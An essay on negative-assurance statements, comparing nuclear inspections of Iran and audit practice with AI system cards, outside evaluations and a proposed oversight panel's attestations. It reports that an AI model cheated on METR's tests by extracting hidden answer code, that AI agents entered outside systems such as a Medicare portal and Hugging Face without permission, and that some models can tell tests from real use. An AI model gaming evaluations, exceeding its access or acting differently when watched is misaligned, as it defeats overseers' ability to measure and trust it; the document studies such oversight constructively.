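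The agency could probably still write that it had found no indication that Iran had diverted this uranium. But inspectors who can't enter a store are unlikely to find that anything is missing, so readers would learn almost nothing from the sentence. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched material, but not what the vehicles carried. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the agency planned to inspect on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

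"Not able to conclude" is close to an auditor's disclaimer and, as Tabnak notes, doesn't prove diversion. A refusal to admit inspectors is stronger evidence of diversion if innocent states rarely refuse. Suppose the reader starts with a 20% chance that a state has diverted material, and that a state that had done so would certainly refuse. If only 5% of innocent states would also refuse, a refusal raises the chance of diversion to about 83%. If 80% of innocent states would refuse because they had just been bombed and feared another attack, it rises only to about 24%. Iran says that American threats against its nuclear facilities prevent talks on restarting inspections. This explanation makes its refusal weaker evidence of diversion, but it provides no assurance about the uranium.

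A state can also violate its safeguards agreement without diverting any nuclear material, by refusing access or failing to report. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for "non-compliance", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while it is under threat of attack, whereas Grossi insists that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its agreement. Settling that dispute would not necessarily show whether Iran has moved any uranium.

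### What treaties and the Board add

The agency's conclusions rest on legally binding agreements, which oblige a state to declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors. Inspectors can test the declarations, and the agency can report a refusal as a breach. Under the agreement with Iran, the Board can also report Iran to the Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", even if it can't prove a diversion. A state therefore can't avoid consequences by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

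The Board also makes it harder for the Secretariat to mislead the public. Its 35 member states include allies and rivals of the states under inspection, and they read the fuller report. Some have their own satellites and intelligence services. A government that thought the Secretariat had hidden a problem could challenge the Secretariat at the next meeting. Unlike an auditor's client, the inspected state doesn't choose the inspectorate or pay its fee, although it can reject individual inspectors.

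The agency remains under pressure despite these arrangements. Military action against Iran has followed the agency's findings twice, in 2025 and 2026, and Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. When the US government offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Grossi wrote to Iran that his inspectors would make efforts to protect confidential information. He needs Iran to believe this for the inspectors to return, but he also has to tell the Board plainly what the inspectors can't verify.

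Another inspectorate could copy the phrase "not in a position to provide assurance". But if that inspectorate worked by invitation, the organisation it inspected could legally end its access, and no board of governments would have the power to respond.

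## What statements of this kind do AI developers and evaluators already make?

AI developers already make negative-assurance statements about their own models, mostly in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe how they tested it. Outside evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements publish similar findings. In 2024, former employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, were publicly asked for something close to a warrant canary. Unlike auditors and nuclear inspectors, these speakers have no common wording or standard of work, so readers have to look up the terms behind each statement.

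### What developers deny

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and reports whether each new model has reached them. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and the summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) contains four denials.

| Danger | What Anthropic denies | Evidence in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | That the model has reached this threshold, called CB-2 | Tests in which it "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1, which had also fallen short |
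| AI speeding up AI research | A "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development" | Internal measures and "consistent" findings from outside testing |
| Computer attacks | Any "indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" | Internal tests, in which it matched or beat two earlier models |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) | Having found "evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" | A comparison with the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 |

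The last two denials, like an auditor's "nothing came to our attention", cover only what Anthropic has found. On weapons, Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that the model lacks the ability, but it concedes that the model has reached the lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns weapons that already exist. It also admits in the summary that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when working as an agent (carrying out tasks on a computer by itself). These admissions make the denials easier to believe.

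Much of the evidence consists of comparisons with earlier models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, a review of an earlier system card, thought it reasonable to give two similar models the same rating. But he complained that the models had already outgrown Anthropic's autonomy tests and that the company was now "going on vibes". Comparisons can also hide gradual change. If each of ten successive models is 5% more capable than the last, the tenth is 63% more capable than the original model, though no single step looked large. For CB-2, Anthropic partly addressed this problem by identifying specific weaknesses that disqualified Mythos 5.1 and finding that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them.

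The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 includes sections on updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. A reader who sees "not reached" in two successive reports should check that both refer to the same threshold.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 contains a comparable denial. OpenAI tested whether the model could speed up the company's own research, using coding and research tasks that included some from its engineers' real work, and reported that the model fell short of the "High" threshold. For biology, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for the "High" level anyway. Readers could therefore tell that OpenAI could not comfortably rule out the danger, which is more useful than an unqualified denial from a company with doubts.

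OpenAI tends to publish less detail than Anthropic. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. A shorter card gives outsiders less to check, though it isn't necessarily less honest.

### What outside evaluators have found

METR, an American non-profit that tests models and reviews developers' risk reports, is the evaluator that appears most often in these documents. According to its *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Unlike an auditor, it therefore doesn't depend on a client's fee, but it does depend on invitations. It also has a duty of secrecy, and its post on protecting confidential information describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed" (METR, 2026).

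For its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, METR combined its own tests with an "assurance checklist", in which OpenAI answered questions about matters METR could not observe, such as whether training had given the model a reason to disguise its written reasoning. The checklist serves the same purpose as the letter that managers sign for an auditor. It gives the evaluator more information, but the evaluator has to trust the answers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's text before publication.

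METR worked under similar terms in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure how long a task the model could complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the result ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered neither figure reliable. This resembles an auditor declining to give an opinion and explaining why. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It also warned that if future models misbehaved much less, it might worry more, because they might have learned to evade detection.

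METR also reviews arguments that developers have already made. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) again received an unredacted version for its next review, which covered the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer who has seen both versions can tell the public whether the redacted passages would change the argument.

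The most revealing review is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer the survey offered was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

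Five of the 16 employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing reply as a denial. The lowest option covered everything from 0% to 50%, so the other 15 could each have put the chance at 40% without changing the published result. Anthropic had also followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct answers that overstated the risk but not those that understated it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the employees it contacted, though METR had seen only summaries of the conversations.

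METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. More importantly, it found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result, so it wrote a second version of the review to match. METR (2026) recommended the original but published both, which let readers see the error as well as the correction.

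The UK government's AI Security Institute has published findings in the same form. In one exercise, it used four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. However, two of the models could tell tests from real use when asked to, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

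### How more access changed the picture

Anthropic named two outside testers of Opus 5.5, Frontier Design and METR, in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. In its summary for the system card, METR (2026) called the work preliminary and said the evaluation "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

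In the same card, Anthropic wrote that findings from external testing were consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. Such a statement can be true but provide little assurance if the test would probably give the same result whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed six weeks later, and METR had much deeper access for it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took this to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

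Anthropic's September statement could still be correct. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, the acceleration due to AI is only 1.6 times, below the threshold of 2. Anthropic had also denied only a "sustained" acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that the Opus 5.5 card contained an estimate of at least 1.5 times, so a careful reader could have seen that the threshold was fairly close. Someone who read only the summary would probably have thought it was further away.

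Even evaluators with good access may become less likely to detect a problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in a METR update from 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If evaluators' tests fall behind but their wording stays the same, readers will learn less from each new clean statement than from the last.

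### Who controls the published text

METR could freely state its main conclusions about AI research at Anthropic, but the company redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, though they can't check the reasoning.

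METR has also given negative assurance about redactions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the cases it notes, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers couldn't learn this from the redactions themselves, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

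Another pilot had stricter terms. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

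| Evaluation, with month of publication | What the evaluators received | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Two versions of the model, its raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's staff "required review and approval of this post" |
| METR on Anthropic's February risk report, May | A non-public supplement and answers in correspondence | Redact it, which METR could disclose, and use a "general ability to veto the publication" |
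| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September | Use of the model over 10 business days | "review and edit the text", after which METR signed off on the final version |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, October | Internal code, documentation and contact with some technical staff | Redact a broad summary, without the evaluators being free to disclose it |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November | "High-access" work with confidential evidence | Redact non-public information, which METR could disclose |

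A developer's veto over publication can skew which reviews readers see, even if the developer never changes a word of them. If 30 of every 100 reviews are critical and developers block half of those, readers see 70 favourable reviews and 15 critical ones, so 82% of published reviews are favourable instead of 70%. For the February risk report, Anthropic made no redactions and didn't use its veto. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review had never appeared, much as they can notice when a warrant canary disappears.

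Anthropic later gave up this power over METR. In October 2026 it said it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it could still require narrowly defined redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic described three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier still need its approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report.

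The phrase "independently evaluated" therefore covers very different arrangements. An evaluator's statement that it found no problems is much stronger evidence if the evaluator could have published bad findings without permission.

### The non-disparagement canaries

Employees often know more about a developer than a visiting evaluator can learn, but contracts may stop them from speaking. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to disparage the company and to keep the terms secret "now and forever". OpenAI threatened that if they refused, it would take back shares they had already earned or stop them from selling those shares. For many employees the shares were worth millions of dollars.

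*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the internet forum LessWrong, proposed a way to find out who was still under a non-disparagement agreement. The writers asked former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI to say so in a comment or an email, and recorded the answers in a public spreadsheet. They estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but counted only seven who had reported that the terms didn't apply to them, including five who had said publicly that OpenAI had released them.

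The writers were most worried about former employees who now worked in AI policy or safety evaluation, including senior staff at the American and British government institutes that test AI models. They argued that the public could hardly trust an evaluation of OpenAI by someone legally barred from criticising it. Three people on the original list of prominent names replied to the appeal, saying they had never signed, and the writers removed them.

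They also removed Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, who had signed the agreement but had recently been released from it. Barnes thought it was probably unenforceable against reasonable criticism, but believed that signing it had probably affected her somewhat, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who kept her agreements and could be trusted with confidential information. In her experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements limited criticism more, as did companies' informal power to stop cooperating with a researcher or make life harder for the researcher's colleagues. Both restraints also apply to outside evaluators.

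Commenters disagreed about how much the agreement prohibited. The writers had read it as a ban on any act that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation, partly because of a clause against interfering with the company's relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and others. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been under the agreement, thought the clause was meant only to stop people from stealing business relationships. One of the writers replied that "interference" in contracts usually means anything that disrupts a business, and that the list of relationships was long enough to cover almost any harm. On 1 June they added a note saying they weren't lawyers and weren't confident that Hilton was wrong.

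Hilton's reading of the interference clause seems more natural, but the same agreement separately banned disparaging statements, and another commenter feared that this ban might cover an evaluation that was especially critical of OpenAI. Hilton pointed out that OpenAI would have looked extremely bad if it had sued. The contract's main effect therefore depended on how restricted each person felt, which outsiders could not observe.

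One former employee explained why even someone OpenAI had released might stay silent. OpenAI's email freed him from his promise not to disparage the company, but not from his promise to keep the agreement secret. He thought he couldn't say "OpenAI released me from my non-disparagement agreement", because that would disclose that he had signed one. He posted his comment only after asking the company for permission and receiving it. Other former employees reported a differently worded email, in which OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, so they presumably had less reason to worry.

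The small number of replies led to a dispute about how to interpret silence. Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone, except a few people whose agreements restricted both sides. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the releases all later told her they had been released. Most people who received the email made no immediate public comment. One of the writers was still surprised that people in policy and evaluation jobs hadn't cleared up the question, since they had good reason to.

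Both could have a point. Suppose OpenAI had released 95% of the signatories. If only 1% of those people announced it, silence would barely change the 5% chance that a given person was still under the agreement. If 80% of people in prominent evaluation jobs would announce a release, silence from one of them would raise that chance to about 21%. The five public releases out of perhaps 500 signatories suggest that the announcement rate for most former employees was closer to 1%.

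The scheme also differed from a warrant canary in two ways. Nobody had promised regular statements, so readers could not notice a missed one, and the secrecy came from a private contract rather than a government gag order. One commenter doubted that the usual legal argument against compelled lies would apply, and warned that a company could write future agreements with such canaries in mind.

### Sincere statements and late discoveries

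Incidents in 2026 show how a developer could say "nothing has come to our attention" in good faith and still mislead readers. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but OpenAI didn't learn of this until August.

Suppose OpenAI had announced on 15 July that nothing had come to its attention to suggest that its agents had entered outside systems they weren't supposed to. As far as the Medicare portal is concerned, the statement would have been sincere and literally true, but anyone who took it to mean that no such entry had happened would have been wrong. If OpenAI had instead used a canary's wording and said that its agents had "never" done this, the statement would have been false, though not a lie. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI connected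 its agents to that attack only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

The scope of a statement can also mislead, as Anthropic's case shows. On 24 July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said that the model showed "no new concerning alignment properties", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Six days later, the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, in incidents dating back to April.

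The two statements are compatible. The July card concerned a different model, and the word "new" limited its claim to a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing "very low" alignment risk. The tests' faulty setup may also explain the break-ins better than bad intentions in the models do. But readers would have been wrong to take the card as general reassurance about how Anthropic's models had been behaving, as were those who took the nuclear inspectors' old conclusion on Iraq to cover the whole country. By September, in the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic was describing the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

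How often a sincere statement is wrong depends on how often incidents occur and how long the developer takes to discover them. Suppose a developer's agents cause three serious incidents a year at random times, and the developer learns of each one after two months. On any given day, there is about a 39% chance that at least one incident has happened that it doesn't yet know about. If it learned of each incident after a week, the chance would fall to about 6%. Faster detection therefore makes a clean statement more informative, even if the developer would eventually discover every incident.

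A developer could also wait before making the statement. With a two-month lag, a statement about the period to 30 June would be unreliable on 1 July but complete by early September. Auditors deal with a similar problem in comfort letters by naming a cut-off date. In the meantime, customers and the organisations whose systems the agents had entered would hear nothing from the developer.

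## Could an AI oversight panel issue comparable attestations?

An AI oversight panel could issue statements much like those of auditors and nuclear inspectors, but only if its contract with the developer protected its right to stop issuing them. It would also need access to the developer's secrets and the right to publish its own conclusions about them. A new Illinois law will give auditors that access from 2028 but leaves publication to the developer. The strongest publication rights so far come from private contracts, which the two sides can rewrite.

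### Who could attest

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden. The bill had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no House amendments.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. From 1 January 2028, each must also hire an outside auditor every year to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

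The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, take no notes and keep them confidential. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

The auditor signs the report, but the developer publishes it. Within 30 days, the developer must post a summary and a copy of the report. In the copy, it may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Even the state's attorney general is entitled only to a redacted version. If the developer's summary is misleading, an auditor bound by a strict confidentiality clause may be unable to correct it.

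A favourable Illinois report will also be narrower than it sounds. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but mostly lets the developer set the danger thresholds, so a developer with a weak framework could follow it and pass.

The Act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives developers some legal reason to keep the denials in system cards accurate. But the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the chance of exposure is 5%, a $1 million fine outweighs only gains below $50,000, which is very little for a company of this size.

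Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. Senate Bill 813 originally would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection against injury claims. A certificate is a positive statement, but publicly withdrawing it would warn readers much as a lapsed canary does. Assembly Bill 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would help readers judge the auditor behind a statement, but wouldn't by itself give auditors the right to make one.

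On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and make a committee of independent directors responsible for fixing problems (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The auditors report to the directors' committee, and none of the four commitments mentions publication, so a company could keep its promise without the public seeing any findings.

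The accord doesn't create a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to develop standard wording for public statements.

That month, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's October terms for METR are more favourable to readers than those of OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research.

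| Who would attest | Authority | Who receives the full findings | Who decides what the public reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | State law, from 2028 | The developer | The developer, within the redaction rules |
| External auditor under the accord | A voluntary promise | A committee of the company's board | The company, unless its contract provides otherwise |
| METR at Anthropic | A private agreement | Anthropic | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
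| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | A pilot agreement | OpenAI | The evaluators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

A developer could combine the best of these by hiring a panel as its auditor and giving it a contractual right to publish its own conclusion, which Illinois law doesn't prohibit. The Act requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The panel could check the same material and publish a short statement on the same schedule.

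### Assurance levels for AI audits

Readers would also need to know how thoroughly the panel had investigated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, depend less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-3 they make even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say the top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

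Accountants' limited and reasonable assurance differ mainly in how much evidence the auditor gathers. The AALs also reflect how far the auditor has to trust the company, which matters because a company with a serious problem has a reason to hide it. Suppose an auditor would find 80% of problems at an honest company but only 20% at a deceptive one, and that half of companies with a problem would be deceptive. The auditor would then find 50% of problems overall, so a clean statement would lower a 10% prior probability of a problem to about 5.3%. If the auditor could find 80% of problems even at deceptive companies, the probability would fall to about 2.2%.

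The higher levels require more access. Brundage and colleagues list a model's internal workings, training processes, the allocation of computing power, management records and interviews with staff. To protect the most sensitive material, a company could show it on its own premises to only some of the auditors, or have an AI system summarise it. If the company used a summary, the auditors would also have to check that the system hadn't left anything out.

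They also want each finding to carry explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when any of them no longer holds. An audit from March may not apply to a model that its developer retrained in April. But the panel would have to choose the conditions carefully. Suppose a developer changes its models or surrounding software at random, an average of six times a quarter. If every change voided the findings, about one finding in 400 would remain valid through the quarter. If only one change in twenty were important enough to void them, about 74% would remain valid.

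The proposal is less demanding about the published report. Auditors and companies could give outsiders a summary or redacted version and send the full text to directors, executives and sometimes regulators. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. That would matter a great deal for a panel bound to secrecy, because someone other than the company could then compare the panel's statements with its files. The paper has 48 authors, who don't necessarily endorse every claim in it, so it is better read as a detailed proposal than as a consensus in the field.

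### Letting staff add public caveats

Employees may know about problems that an auditor would never find. In 2018 Paul Christiano, later head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, proposed that companies make "underlined statements". Beth Barnes of METR described the idea in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. A company would mark a public claim as underlined, and its employees could then anonymously attach caveats or contradictions, which readers would see beside the claim. Barnes thought this would suit promises to pause development at a given capability level until a given safeguard was in place.

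Suppose a company underlines the sentence "Our agents have never entered an outside system without permission." An engineer who knows of a break-in adds, "This has been untrue since June." Readers can see that at least one insider disputes the claim. If no caveat appears, the staff's silence acts as a second negative-assurance statement. How much readers can learn from it depends on how many people would know of a break-in and how willing they would be to speak.

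If 20 employees know about the break-in and each has an independent 10% chance of adding a caveat, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If only three know, the chance falls to 27%. Anonymity also gives three people little protection, since any detail in a caveat would point to them. And the chances wouldn't be independent, because a manager who frightened one of the 20 would probably frighten the others too.

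False or trivial caveats are a problem in large companies. If each of 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of adding one to a given statement, 63% of statements will carry at least one. Readers would soon ignore the caveats. An oversight panel could help by confirming that each caveat's writer worked for the company, asking for evidence, and publishing the caveats it couldn't dismiss. It would also have to run the web page where they appear, so that the company couldn't delete them.

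Illinois's law will give staff who handle serious safety incidents a narrower protection. A developer won't be able to stop them from telling state or federal authorities about a breach of the Act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer will also have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. Neither route lets staff correct a public statement. To adopt Christiano's idea, a company would have to exempt the caveats from its confidentiality agreements, since an employee who gave a truthful caveat could otherwise be in breach of contract.

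### A sample attestation

A panel's statement for one quarter might read as follows. The text is illustrative, and both the panel and the company are invented.

> From 1 July to 30 September 2027, the Panel checked whether Example AI's agents entered outside computer systems without permission. We covered every released and internal model except Model K, whose logs the company refused us. We searched all other agent logs by machine, read 600 sessions chosen at random and interviewed staff. We found no indication of unauthorised entry, and we give this finding Grade B, which means that we found no indication but had incomplete access. If we publish no further statement by 15 February 2028, readers can assume that we could not reach a conclusion.

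The named problem is an event that either happened or didn't. "Example AI is safe" would be impossible to check, and "no serious incidents" would let the company argue about what counts as serious. All six companies in the White House accord have promised to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", so a statement like this would check whether they have kept that promise.

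The panel covers internal models because a model can do harm before its release. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation. Covering "every" model with named exceptions is also safer than listing the models covered, since a company could quietly drop a model from the list between quarters.

Readers can judge how much Model K's missing logs matter only if the panel reports the refusal. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of an unauthorised entry in any quarter, that the panel would detect 80% of entries in the logs it can search, and that 25% of the risk comes from Model K. The panel would then detect 60% of entries overall, and its statement that it found none would lower the reader's estimate to about 4.3%. If the panel had also searched Model K's logs, the estimate would have fallen to about 2.2%. K is a code name,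 so reporting the refusal doesn't reveal what the company is building, although it does reveal that an undisclosed model may exist.

The procedures are included so that readers can tell strong checks from weak ones. By the rule of three, finding no break-ins in 600 random sessions shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.5%. If the agents ran a million sessions that quarter, up to 5,000 could still have involved a break-in. Random reading is therefore a poor way to find rare events, and most of the assurance has to come from the machine search of every log. Reading random sessions is mainly useful for finding misbehaviour that the search wasn't programmed to detect.

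The panel would publish the statement on 15 November, about six weeks after the quarter ended, to allow some time for late discoveries. The company might still learn in December of a break-in that happened in September, so the panel also needs a way to withdraw a published statement.

The grades work like the IAEA's standard phrases, in which the wording depends partly on access.

| Grade | Meaning |
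|---|---|
| A | No indication found, access complete |
| B | No indication found, access incomplete |
| C | No conclusion possible |
| D | Problem found |

The panel could add an AAL to the grade. "A at AAL-1" would mean that the panel received everything it asked for and found nothing, but had to take much of the material on trust.

With the last sentence, readers know in advance how to interpret silence, as they do with a well-built canary. The panel should still keep two people ready to publish on time, to avoid false alarms.

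### Three events

Suppose that in December the panel discovers that an agent entered a hospital supplier's computers in October. It can't issue an A or a B for that quarter, so it issues a D. It might first give the supplier a few days to fix the vulnerability, then report in one sentence that it found an unauthorised entry and that the company has informed the victim.

The company might ask for a B because it has already fixed the fault. Accountants allow something similar when a company corrects its figures before publication, since the published accounts are then accurate. But repairing the fault doesn't undo the break-in. If the panel had instead promised to report whether the company's controls were adequate, a repair just before the deadline could have produced a clean statement, and the public would never have learned what happened in October.

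The D might be the only public notice of the break-in. Illinois's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but its definition of those incidents centres on death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A break-in that hurt nobody may not qualify. Even if the developer did report it, the public couldn't obtain the report through a freedom-of-information request.

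In the second case, the company refuses to hand over the logs of any internal model in January. The panel can still search the released models, so the company argues for a B. The panel needs a rule set in advance, such as issuing a C whenever the refused systems account for more than a third of all agent activity. Without one, it would have to choose the grade during a dispute with the company that gives it access.

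As with Iran's refusal to admit inspectors, readers can infer less from a company's refusal the more often innocent companies also refuse. A panel can make refusals more informative by agreeing with the company at the start which secrets it will never ask for. If the company then refuses a request for anything else, there are fewer innocent explanations.

In the third case, the company dismisses the panel on 10 January. If the contract allows a final statement, the panel can announce the dismissal, report how far it had got and say whether it had raised a concern that the company hadn't answered. If the contract forbids this, readers see only that no statement has appeared by the end of 15 February. They know from the November text that the panel reached no conclusion, but they can't tell whether it found a break-in, lost access or was dismissed.

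American listed companies must give notice within four days when an auditor leaves, but Illinois's audit rules have no such requirement. A developer faces a fine if it doesn't have its annual audit done, but it could switch to a more agreeable auditor and still comply. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. For a panel, the most useful of these would require the company to announce any dismissal within days and give the replacement a right to talk to its predecessor.

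### Why the contract has to protect silence

A company with a warrant canary relies on limits to what the government can force it to say. An oversight panel mostly couldn't rely on those limits, because the First Amendment restricts governments rather than private companies, and the panel's duty of secrecy would come from a contract it chose to sign. Such a contract can restrict speech and might also require it. For example, a panel could agree to issue "the usual statement" every quarter and later find that the statement was no longer true.

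One commenter on the OpenAI post, who wasn't a lawyer, found nothing that would prevent a contract from requiring false speech, but thought a court might throw out such a duty as unconscionable or contrary to public policy. A court would probably refuse to make a panel deceive the public about a serious danger. But the panel's statement may be due before a court can rule, and the company could still sue for damages or end the panel's access.

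Confidentiality clauses are a more likely threat. OpenAI's agreement with departing staff forbade them to disclose its terms to anyone "directly or indirectly". If a panel accepted similar wording for its findings, the company could argue that a missing statement disclosed the problem indirectly. Opponents of warrant canaries make the same argument, and the panel's own instruction to readers about silence would support it. The contract should therefore contain something like this illustrative clause:

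> The Panel may withhold, qualify or withdraw any statement at any time. Doing so is not a breach of confidentiality, whatever readers infer from it. Nothing in this agreement obliges the Panel to issue a statement it does not believe.

Several other terms would stop a company from achieving the same result by indirect means.

| Contract term | What the company could do without it |
|---|---|
| The panel publishes on a website that it controls | Delay a statement or take it down |
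| The company has ten days to request redactions, and the panel may disclose them | Stretch its review past the deadline, or cut text without readers knowing |
| Late material counts as refused | Hand over the logs the night before publication |
| The panel serves a fixed term, with its fee paid even after dismissal | Use the threat of dismissal to influence a grade |
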